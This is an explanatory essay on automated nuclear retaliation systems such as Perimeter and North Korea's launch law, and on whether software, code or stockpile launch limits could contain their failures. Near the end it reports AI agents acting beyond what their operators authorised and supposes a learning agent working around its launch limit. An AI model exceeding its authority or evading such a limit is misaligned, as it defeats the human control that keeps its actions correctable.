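# Can an automated nuclear command system be safely limited to launching a few weapons?

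## Automatic nuclear retaliation and the idea of a launch limit

An automated nuclear command system can issue or pass on a nuclear launch order once set conditions are met, with little or no human decision at that moment. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union brought into service in the 1980s and which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". North Korea wrote automatic nuclear retaliation into law in 2022. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have twice urged the United States to build such a system.

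The standard worry about such systems is that a fault or false alarm could start a nuclear war that nobody chose. One possible safeguard is a launch limit, the largest number of weapons that the system can release before a person must give a new order. A limit of three weapons rather than three thousand would restrict the scale of a failure, though such a failure would still kill a great many people. Whether a limit could make automation safe depends on much more than the number, starting with how nuclear forces receive their orders.

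### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment a government uses to direct its nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director on the US National Security Council, includes both the chain of command and the technical means of reaching the forces. In an attack, the system works in four steps. The first is warning, in which satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and, in the American system, long-range radars then have to confirm it. The second is the decision, which in the United States belongs to the president alone. The order is then sent as a coded message, and the crews who receive it carry it out.

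War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), by Lowther and McGiffin, quotes an estimate that an American president would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning, look at the options and choose. The apparatus for passing on orders is large. Russia's missile forces run theirs from a bunker thirty metres underground in the Moscow district, in constant contact with almost 6,000 officers on duty, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*.

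Much of this machinery exists for a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive an enemy's first attack. An enemy who expects a second strike has little to gain from attacking first. But surviving missiles are useless unless someone is alive to order their launch and a working channel can carry the order. A handful of warheads aimed at leaders and communications, an attack known as decapitation, might therefore prevent retaliation when an attack on hundreds of silos could not. Both the Soviet Union and the United States feared this. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a set of declassified American studies of the problem. According to the command specialist Bruce Blair (2014), they all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the US leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders.

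A government with this fear has several options, all with drawbacks. It can launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed, and accept that sensors are sometimes wrong. It can give commanders conditional launch authority in advance, as successive US presidents did for senior and mid-grade generals and admirals. It can establish a line of succession, or it can automate retaliation. Blair attributes the Soviet choice to the politics of a leadership that was used to control from the top and would not delegate launch authority. It instead dug deep bunkers and built a system to automate retaliation, and it also adopted launch on warning.

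Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, has the same problem in a purer form, because all authority over the weapons runs through him. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis on a website that specialises in North Korea, examines his options. A named successor might become a rival. Giving generals launch authority would require trust that Kim has not shown, as he replaces his senior officers far more often than his father or grandfather did. A pre-recorded order would not require him to share power with anyone. For a ruler like Kim, automation may therefore be the option with the least political risk at home, whatever risks it creates abroad.

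### Three kinds of human control

Writers on automation sort human control into three kinds. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop the action in time. For example, suppose a president has a cancel button that works for four minutes after the machine starts a launch sequence. If word of the launch takes five minutes to reach him, he is out of the loop, even though the button nominally puts him on it.

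The scale also leaves open what counts as one action. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region strike their targets without further approval from him. He adds that the United States has no such nuclear delivery systems. In this example, a human is in the loop once, for what might be a very large number of weapons. The American pledge of 2022 to keep a human in the loop concerns presidential decisions to start and to end nuclear use, and seems to permit this.

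It is easy to misplace a real system on the scale. Crews of the American Minuteman missiles, which stand in underground silos, must answer a prompt every six hours. If they do not answer within ten minutes, the equipment classes them as dead and starts monitoring for a launch command from an airborne command post. Some readers of *Air Force Magazine*'s description took this arrangement for an American dead hand. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that the missiles still need a valid launch code from outside and that no aircraft sends one by default, so the fallback bypasses the crew but still depends on the president's decision.

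The United States once had a system more like Perimeter. From 1963 until the early 1990s, the Air Force kept rockets that carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. In a nuclear war, a person would still have had to decide to fire one of these rockets, which could then have flown over the missile fields and broadcast the launch code to silos whose ordinary links had failed.

### How Perimeter works, and how automatic it is

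Perimeter also relies on rockets that broadcast an order. Its status today is hard to establish from open sources, but accounts from the 1990s and 2000s agree on most of the sequence:

1. In a crisis, officials send a coded message to the system's bunkers and switch it on.
2. Ground sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions. Seismic shock, light and air pressure are the ones that Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists.
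3. The system checks whether its links to the top military commanders still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, the command rockets lift off.
5. From about thirty miles up, the rockets broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles, which then launch even if their own crews are dead.

Accounts differ on the third and fourth steps. In Lowther and McGiffin's account, the system treats lost contact alone as proof of a decapitation strike. In the 1993 *New York Times* story quoted by The War Zone, the system requires both explosions and lost contact. This difference matters a lot for safety, because a failed cable or a power cut could break contact without an attack, but would not shake the ground or cause a flash in the sky over Moscow.

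On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched forty minutes apart. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) identified the launches as a rehearsal of Perimeter, which it described as a system that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top nuclear commanders were dead or out of action. This was the usual Western view for years, but later accounts left the decision to people. The journalist David Hoffman, whose book on the subject came out in 2009, described three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker. A Soviet leader who could not tell whether a warning was real would flip a switch to pass the decision to them. If the Kremlin then fell, the officers would have to decide whether to fire the command rockets. According to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Nicholas Thompson's article in *Wired*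 the same year described one man with a launch button.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "automatic", which covers two separate links in the chain. The first runs from the sensors to the command rockets, and accounts conflict on whether these rockets launch automatically once the conditions are met or an officer launches them. The second runs from the command rockets to the missiles in their silos, and no account places a person there. So a writer who calls Perimeter automatic can be right about the second link even if three officers staff the first. The later accounts probably deserve more weight on the first link, because they draw on Russians who knew the system, whereas the two reports from 1993 appeared in the same newspaper and may share a source.

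Still, three officers in a bunker provide only weak human control. By the time they must choose, their leaders have already authorised them to act, the instruments show nuclear explosions, and there is no one left to consult. They are formally in the loop, but nobody knows how often such a crew would refuse to launch.

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, two of the Russians in Thompson's article, defend Perimeter with an argument that every critic of automation has to answer. As quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, they say its builders meant it to restrain their own side. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can switch the system on and wait instead of launching on a doubtful warning. On this view, an automatic system should be compared with a frightened leader who has ten minutes to decide based on a radar screen, and it is not obvious that relying on the leader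 is safer.

Perimeter also shows that a launch limit would have to count the weapons that obey the launch order. The system itself fires only command rockets, which carry transmitters. According to Blair, thousands of warheads could follow. Limiting the system to three command rockets would not limit the attack, since a single broadcast can release the whole surviving force.

### What North Korea's law provides

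North Korea's rule is in a published legal text, so it should be easier to establish than Perimeter's, but two texts are in circulation and news reports have conflated them.

The automatic clause is part of the law on nuclear forces policy that North Korea's parliament passed on 8 September 2022. It applies when an enemy attack endangers the command and control system over the nuclear forces. *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022), a Reuters report, quotes the clause in the state news agency's English: "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately to destroy the hostile forces". The strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance". *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) also quotes this phrase. The same law gives Kim sole authority over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

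The constitution is a separate document. North Korea's parliament wrote nuclear policy into it in 2023, as DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023) reported, and revised it again in March 2026. South Korea's government released the new text in May, and North Korea's own web portal posted it in November, according to Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*. In the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), Article 89 gives command over the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The article permits delegation but sets no trigger for a launch, and it does not contain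 the word "automatically". Huh (2026), in *North Korea's new constitution deepens split with Seoul*, and Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, do not include an automatic strike among the main changes they list.

The confusion is visible in Bulin's article, which is headlined *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* but describes Article 89 as being about delegation. Fox News called the automatic clause an "updated provision", yet the sentence it quoted is almost identical to the one from 2022. Parliament may also have made small changes to the nuclear law in 2026, but the quotation does not show this. A report that places the automatic clause in "Article 3" must be referring to the nuclear law, because Article 3 of the constitution defines citizenship, according to the Pyongyang Examiner's translation, *Constitution of the Democratic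 People’s Republic of Korea (2026)* (2026).

Analysts disagree about how new the delegation is. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reads Article 89 as the first North Korean text to mention delegation of nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article very likely makes an old practice public, and reads the 2022 law as already devolving authority. 38 North's earlier analysis found nothing in that law to suggest that launch authority would pass to a successor. The quoted clause fits the earlier reading better because it refers to a plan and doesn't name anyone who would take over.

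Nobody outside North Korea knows what equipment, if any, the word "automatically" refers to, but most informed guesses involve people following instructions rather than a machine. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Reuters that he expected organisational steps, such as a senior party official confirming that Kim had died in the conflict, which would release the weapons for use. 38 North suggested that Kim might prepare an order in advance for available weapons at pre-designated sites to be fired at pre-assigned targets, and that surviving leaders would be unable to review it. The law sets up a command organisation to help Kim decide on and carry out nuclear strikes. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, the South Korean scholar Jun Bong-geun expects that organisation's role to be nominal and argues that the automatic clause greatly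 raises the risk of nuclear use by accident or miscalculation.

North Korea's trigger condition supports his worry. On the two-condition account, Perimeter acts only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Under the North Korean clause, an attack need only put the command system "in danger", so it need not be nuclear or successful. A conventional missile strike on a communications centre would seem to be enough.

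### A president's choices, made in advance

Lowther and McGiffin first made their case in 2019 and renewed it in 2024, by which time both worked at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies. They start from the problem that a president has ten minutes to decide how to respond to an attack. New weapons shorten the time between detection and impact, and presidents, they complain, do not take part in the exercises that would prepare them to use that time. They propose that presidents decide in advance. After an election, the new president would review a comprehensive set of possible attacks on the United States with advisers and choose a preferred response to each, and technicians would enter the choices into the system.

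The system then runs in one of two modes. In manual mode, it processes warning data faster than present equipment and, once an attack is under way, shows the president the response closest to the earlier choice, but the president still decides. In automatic mode, it detects the incoming weapons, matches the attack to the closest pre-selected response and authorises that response itself. In a crisis, a president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy, hoping to deter an attack. The evidence on whether automation makes a threat more credible is mixed. As a safeguard, several algorithms of different design would examine the same data at each stage, and the system would bring in a human if they disagreed.

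The paper says its design "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority". This is partly right, because the president has chosen each response, but that choice was made months or years earlier, for a described attack. In automatic mode, the machine judges whether that attack is now happening and whether it resembles scenario 14 more than scenario 15, and false alarms corrupt that judgment.

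| System | What happens at the moment of launch | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Present US procedure | The president picks an option and crews execute a coded order | In the loop |
| Perimeter, as Blair described it in 1993 | Retaliation begins automatically once the commanders are dead or cut off | Out of the loop |
| Perimeter, in Hoffman's account | Three duty officers decide whether to fire the command rockets | In the loop, without the leader |
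| North Korea's 2022 law, as 38 North reads it | People pass on an order that Kim prepared earlier | In the loop in form; nobody reviews the order |
| US proposal, manual mode | The system suggests a response and the president decides | In the loop |
| US proposal, automatic mode | The system matches the attack to a response and authorises it | On the loop if the president can switch it off in time, otherwise out |

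A person also switches on Perimeter and the automatic mode of the American proposal, and defenders of automation can fairly call that decision human control. The person decides whether to run the risk, but that decision does nothing to reduce the size of a mistake once the system is running.

### From a pre-selected response to a launch limit

The American proposal already contains most of what a launch limit needs. Let the president study *k* scenarios and choose a response of *r*₁ weapons for the first, *r*₂ for the second, and so on up to *r*ₖ. Whatever the sensors report, the system can only pick a response from this list. The most it can release in answer to one attack is therefore

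*L* = max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₖ).

Suppose the president chooses one weapon in reply to a single incoming missile, four in reply to any larger attack of up to ten missiles, and six in reply to anything larger than that. Then *L* is six, whether or not the warning is accurate. A sensor fault that looks like a thousand missiles triggers the launch of six weapons, as does a real attack by a thousand. A launch limit is attractive as a safety measure because it seems to contain errors that nobody has thought of, without having to prevent them.

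This limit could fail in two ways. First, if the response to the largest attack is "everything", *L* is the entire arsenal, and small numbers elsewhere in the list offer no protection. Second, *L* limits only one match, while a launch limit has to cover everything the system does until a person gives a new order. If the system classed three waves of false signals as three large attacks, it would release eighteen weapons. To prevent this, it would have to lock itself after the first response. The War on the Rocks article describes no such lock and specifies no number of weapons. It calls for responses that fit the attack, and presumably some of those would be enormous. The scheme would become a launch limit if a president filled the list with small numbers and the engineers added the lock.

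Analysts at 38 North describe something close to a launch limit in the "hybrid", one of their five models of command for North Korea. It would confine the risks of delegated authority to a limited number of elite units with short-range weapons, while Kim kept strict control of the long-range missiles. This restricts which weapons can be launched without a new order from the top, and so indirectly limits how many. The model gives this authority to soldiers, but the same restriction could apply to a machine.

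They also argue that an automatic model suits only "spasmodic" retaliation, which aims at maximum destruction with little thought for what follows. Limited or controlled use, in their view, requires people who can judge the situation as it develops. This seems too strong as a claim about engineering, because a one-way order can launch three missiles as easily as all of them. It is more convincing as a claim about strategy. Unlike an all-out strike, a strike with three warheads leaves almost everything still to be decided, and the system is built on the premise that the people who should decide may be dead.

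A launch limit can be enforced in two ways. A release limit uses software or launch codes to restrict how many weapons can be fired from a larger ready stock. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman missiles in silos, according to The War Zone, so a system with authority to launch six would leave 394 others fuelled and held back by software. Under a stock limit, no weapons beyond the permitted number are physically ready to fire. If the system controls six missiles and the warheads for the rest are in a depot, no software fault can cause a seventh launch.

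A stock limit will usually be the safer of the two, but it can weaken in a crisis. In the automatic model that 38 North describes, North Korea might well store warheads and missiles separately in peacetime. In a crisis, Kim would order his forces to join them together and disperse them. The physical limit would then be loosest just when he had most reason to rely on the automatic order. A stock limit can make automation safe only if it holds while the system is switched on, and governments switch such systems on in the weeks when they are also getting everything else ready.

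A launch limit also needs to specify whether it counts missiles or warheads, because a single missile can carry several warheads, each with its own target. A limit of six missiles allows six targets to be destroyed if each missile carries one warhead, but forty-eight if each carries eight. Engineers will find missiles the more convenient unit because a launcher fires missiles, but the damage on the ground depends on the number of warheads and their explosive power. If each missile carries *m* warheads, a limit of *L* missiles is a limit of *L* × *m* warheads, so judging what the limit protects against requires knowing both *L* and *m*.

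With the terms fixed, the case that a launch limit would make an automated nuclear command system safe rests on five premises:

1. **The limit holds.** The system cannot release more than the permitted number of warheads without a new human order, even when some part of it has failed or an intruder has tampered with it.
2. **Reloading is slow enough for people to step in.** The reload time, from an empty launcher to one that can fire again, exceeds the correction time, from the start of a failure to the moment people can stop it. This premise helps only a stock limit. Behind a release limit the next weapons are already loaded, and everything rests on the first premise.
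3. **The damage from a few weapons is tolerable.** The system's damage potential, meaning the harm it can do before people stop it or it runs out of weapons, stays within what the countries involved could survive and would accept as the price of a rare failure.
4. **The other side's reply stays small.** The country under attack, which cannot know at first that a machine has made a mistake, answers with few weapons or none.
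5. **The limited force still deters.** An enemy who knows the limit still expects to lose more from a first strike than it could gain. Otherwise there is no reason to run the risk of automation in the first place. A lower limit makes the damage easier to bear and a small reply more likely, but it also weakens the threat, so the argument needs a single number that is low enough for the third and fourth premises and high enough for this one.

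## Limits set by software and launch codes

An engineer could enforce a release limit with a counting rule in the launch software, with codes that unlock only some of the weapons, or with a rule that several launch centres must agree before anything fires. Governments adopted codes and agreement rules long ago to stop people from launching without authority, but the danger with an automated system is a mistaken order that passes every formal check.

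### A counting rule in the software

Under a counting rule, the software holds the launch limit, *L*, and a count, *c*, of the weapons it has released since a person last gave an order. Before each release, it checks whether *c* is below *L*. If so, it releases one weapon and adds one to *c*. Otherwise it releases nothing until a person resets the count. Engineers can test a rule this short far more thoroughly than the warning and launch software around it.

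The rule is most useful against false warnings. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies everything the sensors would report during an attack. A counting rule would still have stopped the response at *L*.

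A software limit is weaker against faults in the launch machinery. Every missile above the limit can still fire, and only a check of the launch count against the limit prevents it. The count has to survive a power cut, include every order that reaches the missiles, and match the number of weapons that each order launches. Otherwise the software can apply the limit correctly to a wrong count.

### Codes that unlock only some weapons

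A permissive action link is a lock on a nuclear weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone inserts a prescribed code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to fit such locks to all the nuclear weapons that the United States had dispersed to NATO commands. An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four aims that a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

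1. to stop a single deranged individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
4. to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

Wiesner expected the equipment of the time to do well on the first aim and to deter the unauthorised use described in the third. All four aims concern people who lack authority, not how many weapons a valid order releases.

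The memo did mention the option of "different combination numbers for different weapons", which a launch limit would need. Under such a code partition, planners divide the weapons into groups, give each group its own code, and send out only the codes for the weapons they mean to use. American launch orders already work like this. If the president picks a limited option, the crews receive a selective unlock code that lets them fire specific missiles at specific targets (Blair, Philippe and Weiner 2020, *Right of Launch*). The crews have the keys to fire other missiles but lack the codes. In silos and on submarines, this launch code limits which missiles the crews can fire, because technicians unlock the permissive action links before they fit the warheads to the missiles.

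A code partition is stronger than a counting rule because the machine does not contain the information needed to fire the next missile, but only if the other codes are kept somewhere else. The history of the Minuteman also shows that a code can exist for years without restricting anyone. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says that until 1977 the code that enabled the missiles was eight zeros, and that crews knew it and had to confirm, as a checklist step, that the panel was set to it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code was ever used. By Blair's account, the Strategic Air Command installed new panels in 1977, and from then on crews needed a code from outside. According to the command's own history, which he quotes, it made the change because it wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty, which required taking the code out of the launch centre.

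The limit on an automated system also depends on where the codes are. If its computer stores the codes for all 400 missiles and its software chooses which six to send, the partition is only a counting rule. The codes for the other 394 have to be held by people who can decide whether to use them, somewhere the computer cannot reach.

Those people would be under pressure to load more codes than the limit needs. Blair and his co-authors explain that a president might send extra codes with a limited strike because a missile could fail to fire, a target could survive, or communications could break down before the next decision. The president could send codes for specific back-up strikes, or the universal unlock code, which frees crews to launch everything they have. Revoking that permission is slow because new codes have to travel physically to every missile base and submarine, which often takes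 a full day for a base and can take days or weeks for submarines at sea. Blair and his co-authors conclude that the United States should rely less on limited nuclear options. The reasons for sending extra codes apply with more force to a machine designed to act after its owners are dead, because nobody will be there to send a second code if the first three missiles fail.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes use control as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delay is valuable because it gives guards or commanders time to arrive, so it is much less useful when they may be dead.

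### Agreement between launch centres

The United States also requires launch crews to agree. Each squadron of fifty Minuteman missiles has five launch crews of two officers. When an order arrives, each crew checks it against codes from a safe, enters the number of the strike plan, and unlocks the missiles with the code in the order. At the set time, both officers turn their keys together, which counts as one vote to launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused, as *All the King's Weapons* notes (Knight-Boyle, 2025).

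Under this rule, one crew cannot launch alone, and several crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. Suppose each of the five crews has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly voting to launch, and the crews err independently. If one vote were enough, the chance of a wrongful launch would be about one in 200. Requiring two votes lowers it to about 10 × (1/1,000)², or one in 100,000, because there are ten possible pairs of crews.

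But this result depends on the crews making mistakes independently. A false order with valid codes would reach all five crews at once, and they would all be right to obey it. Ten launch computers running the same program would be even less independent, because people differ in how they react to an order that seems strange.

Voting also does not limit how many weapons are launched, since two votes can launch one missile or all fifty. Designers would have to require a new agreement for each weapon beyond the permitted number, and sites can agree only while they can communicate. Waiving this requirement when the links are down would remove the limit in the conditions the system was built for, while keeping it would let an enemy prevent retaliation by cutting the links.

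The waiver is tempting, and even a proposal to restrict presidential launch orders includes one. *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, 2018) would require the next two people in the line of succession to approve any launch. If the Pentagon's command centre could not reach both, one approval would be enough, and in the worst case the president could act alone. The proposal seems sound for human decisions, because contact would rarely be lost and a person would still have to give the order, but lost contact is the normal condition for automatic retaliation.

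### Submarines and the authority to fire when cut off

The people who must cooperate to launch missiles from an American submarine are all on board. There are reportedly four of them: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. They also need a code from outside, as Minuteman crews do, but submarines have had this requirement only since 1997. Until then, Knight-Boyle writes, submarine crews that had lost contact with the command authority still had the technical ability to fire.

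Submarines also make it hard to say when an order has ended. After firing a missile, a submarine can pause its launch sequence and resume it later without repeating the whole pre-launch checklist. Blair and his co-authors note that if the president authorised back-up strikes along with the first, the crew can carry them out without new presidential authority. Even with no malfunction, an observer would see one missile followed by silence and could not tell whether the crew had finished or only paused. After the first response, the lock that enforces a launch limit must therefore stop the firing and also cancel the authority to fire, and no pause or restart may restore that authority.

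From 1957 to 1968, the United States had standing orders that resembled automatic retaliation, though people would have carried them out. The orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson changed them after every adviser at an October 1968 meeting recommended it. Later presidents continued to withdraw advance authority from commanders. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the reason was a gradual recognition that "the risks outweighed the benefits". The last formal authority, withdrawn apparently in 1992, allowed the commander of North American air defence to use low-yield weapons over American or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Its long survival is mild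 evidence that governments tolerate a limited delegation for longer than an unlimited one.

### Counting when the links are cut

A limit on total launches also depends on communications. Ten sites can share a running total and all stop when it reaches three, but if the links between them fail, each site needs its own quota because no site has a record of what the others have fired.

Suppose *N* sites have a quota of *q* weapons each, and *S* sites survive an attack. The surviving sites fire *S* × *q* weapons. If the links fail when there has been no attack, all the sites are intact and fire *N* × *q* weapons, so the real launch limit is *N* × *q*. The table applies this to ten sites, with assumed numbers.

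| Event | Sites able to fire | Weapons fired, quota of one | Weapons fired, quota of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack destroys nine sites | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| An attack destroys seven sites | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| An attack kills the leaders and cuts the links but hits no site | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| The links fail and there is no attack | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The system launches the most weapons when the fewest sites have been lost. If a government thinks three weapons are too few after losing seven sites, it can raise the quota to four and get twelve, but it then has to accept forty if the links fail with all ten sites intact. In general, a government that wants *R* weapons after an attack that leaves *S* sites must set the quota at *R* / *S*, which makes the launch limit *R* × *N* / *S*. Preparing for a heavier attack therefore means permitting a larger accidental launch. To get twelve weapons from a single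 surviving site, the government would have to accept a limit of 120.

The site computers could also require evidence of nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does according to some accounts. This would make the case in the last row of the table less likely but would not affect the case in the row above it. A decapitation strike with one warhead on the capital could meet both conditions and leave all ten sites intact, in which case the system would launch forty weapons in response.

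Missiles that fail widen the gap further. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* finds that the American calculation of weapon reliability excludes the figure for whether crews will receive and execute a valid order, so the overall chance that an order leads to a working strike is unknown. Planners who are unsure of this chance will probably add a margin. If they assume that four in five missiles work and still want twelve working missiles from three surviving sites, each site needs a quota of five, and the launch limit rises from forty to fifty.

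A more flexible rule might let surviving sites take over the quotas of destroyed ones. This would work better than fixed quotas if the survivors stayed in contact after an attack, but much worse if the links failed by accident. Suppose ten sites are meant to launch ten weapons in total, and each site divides ten by the number of sites that still respond, including itself. With everything working, each launches one. If three sites survive an attack and remain in contact, each launches three, for a total of nine. But a site cannot distinguish a destroyed neighbour from a broken cable, so if all the links fail without an attack, each site counts only itself and launches ten, for a total of a hundred.

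Planners can set a firm limit that doesn't depend on working links if they choose the weapons in advance. They could give three of the ten sites a quota of one and the other seven a quota of zero, and keep the codes for those seven elsewhere. No failure of communications could then release more than three weapons. However, retaliation would be less certain. If an attack destroys seven sites at random, the chance that it destroys all three armed ones is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, or about 29 per cent, and on average fewer than one of the three survives. An enemy who learned which three were armed could target them.

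The problem is smaller if the weapons are on a platform that an enemy cannot easily find. For one submarine that is almost sure to survive, *N* and *S* are both one, and the submarine can keep its own count without outside communication. An advocate of a launch limit should therefore prefer a few hard-to-find platforms to many vulnerable silos.

### When the limiter fails with the launcher

Suppose the launch system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of starting a launch without cause, and the limiter has a one in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the two faults are independent, the chance of an unlimited accidental launch is one in a million a year. Now suppose that one launch-system fault in ten also disables the limiter. The chance rises to about one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times higher, because the two faults are no longer independent.

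This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. In 2011, an earthquake cut grid power to the Fukushima nuclear power station in Japan, which had thirteen backup generators. The resulting tsunami came over the flood walls and knocked out twelve of them because they stood on low ground. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the case to warn about weapons that act without human approval.

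A limiter could fail along with the launcher if they share sensors, software or a maintenance team. If the limiter's quota depends on how many explosions the sensors detect, a sensor fault that starts a launch can also raise the limit. If both run on the same software, one faulty update can affect both. If the same team maintains them, a technician who misreads the manual will make the same mistake on both. The ten sites in the example would also share all three with each other. Scharre argues that identical autonomous weapons can all fail in the same way at the same time, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. So ten copies of one limiter offer little more protection than one.

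Normal accident theory gives a reason to expect such failures even in well-run systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it from cases such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads faster than people can respond.

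A limiter is one more part that can interact with the rest of the system. At Three Mile Island, a safety device, the automatic relief valve, made the accident worse. Moisture from a leaking seal had shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for a different system hid the light that would have shown it. Pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have, but it then stuck open and let out a third of the cooling water. The operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that it was stuck.

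An "inevitable" accident may still take a very long time to happen. A system with a one in 1,000 chance of accident each year has about a 5 per cent chance over fifty years, and a government might accept that. The more troubling part of the theory, as Scharre presents it, is that designers often cannot work out the true rate in advance, because they did not foresee the combinations of events that cause accidents.

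Researchers who study high-reliability organisations disagree with this pessimism. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people have run complex and dangerous operations for decades with few disasters. They credit constant training, backup equipment, and the habit of reporting small errors before they grow. In Wiese's article, officers make a similar case for the missile force, describing layers of redundancy with no single point of failure, monthly simulator training, and a screening programme for everyone with access to nuclear weapons. They can also point out that the United States has never launched a nuclear missile by accident.

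Blair is more sceptical, citing nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, ranging from mechanical failures to deliberate breaches of safety rules. But a high-reliability organisation would also expect roughly this record of many small incidents and no catastrophe, so the figures do not settle the dispute.

Even if the optimists are right about missile crews, their explanation applies poorly to automatic retaliation. Crews become reliable through practice and correction, but an automatic system might have to work only once, after damage that no exercise can reproduce, when the people who would have noticed a small error may be dead.

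American warheads show that engineers can make safeguards independent with enough effort. Each warhead contains two barriers called stronglinks, which usually need different signals to open, so a flaw in one leaves the other in place. A third component, the weaklink, fails before the stronglinks do in a fire or crash and leaves the warhead unable to detonate. A person must enter the signal for one of the stronglinks, and designers may not store that signal in the weapon. A machine that supplied the signal itself would break this rule, unless officials counted a choice the president made months earlier as human intent.

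A limiter could copy the idea of two independent barriers, but it would have trouble copying the weaklink, which is meant to make a warhead useless in an accident such as a crash. The owners of an automatic launch site want it to fire even when bombs are falling around it, so the designers must decide what happens when the limiter itself breaks. If a broken limiter blocks every launch, an attack that damages limiters also prevents retaliation. Letting launches continue without the limiter avoids this, but then the same damage removes the limit. No setting is both safe in an accident and dependable in a war, and a government that cares enough about retaliation to automate it will be tempted to let the launches continue.

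Stock markets offer a more encouraging example. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes, regulators pursued automatic circuit breakers that halt trading if prices drop too fast. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of them tripped. These limiters run on the exchanges, which have the price data, and are separate from the trading programs they restrain. Launch sites cut off from each other have no central point like an exchange, but a device at each site whose only function was to hold the launch codes would still be separate from the program it restrained.

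In 2026, developers and outside investigators reported several cases of AI agents acting beyond what their operators had authorised. A simple rule-based launcher follows fixed instructions and, unlike these agents, does not choose its own steps towards a goal. It can fire wrongly if its inputs, rules or equipment are faulty, but it will not look for a way around its limit. Engineers can also, at least in principle, trace how it gets from input to output, whereas Lin describes the inner workings of advanced machine learning as generally incomprehensible to people. He argues that a safeguard against an accidental launch by an AI would have to work independently of the AI. If a government replaced the fixed rules with a learning agent, a rule in the same computer limiting the number of launches would offer little assurance, and the codes for every weapon beyond the permitted few would have to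 stay out of the agent's reach.

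## Limits set by ammunition and reloading

A limit set by the stock of ready missiles needs no counter or code, because a launcher can't fire more missiles than it has ready, whatever commands its software sends. Relying on this limit also assumes that people will find and stop the fault before anyone can load more missiles. This is usually true of nuclear missiles, because reloading them takes hours at best and often far longer. But most of the harm a failing launcher can do comes from the missiles it already holds, and slow reloading doesn't prevent that harm.

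### The runaway gun

A runaway gun is a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. Scharre uses it to illustrate what an autonomous weapon could do, according to an article on the news site Common Dreams (2021). The gun stops when its ammunition runs out, but a gunner can stop it sooner by breaking the ammunition belt, or can at least try to point it somewhere harmless, whereas an autonomous weapon has nobody beside it to do either. The article adds that such a weapon could behave this way without being defective. A nuclear launcher that was working properly would also launch all its weapons in response to a false warning that looked real.

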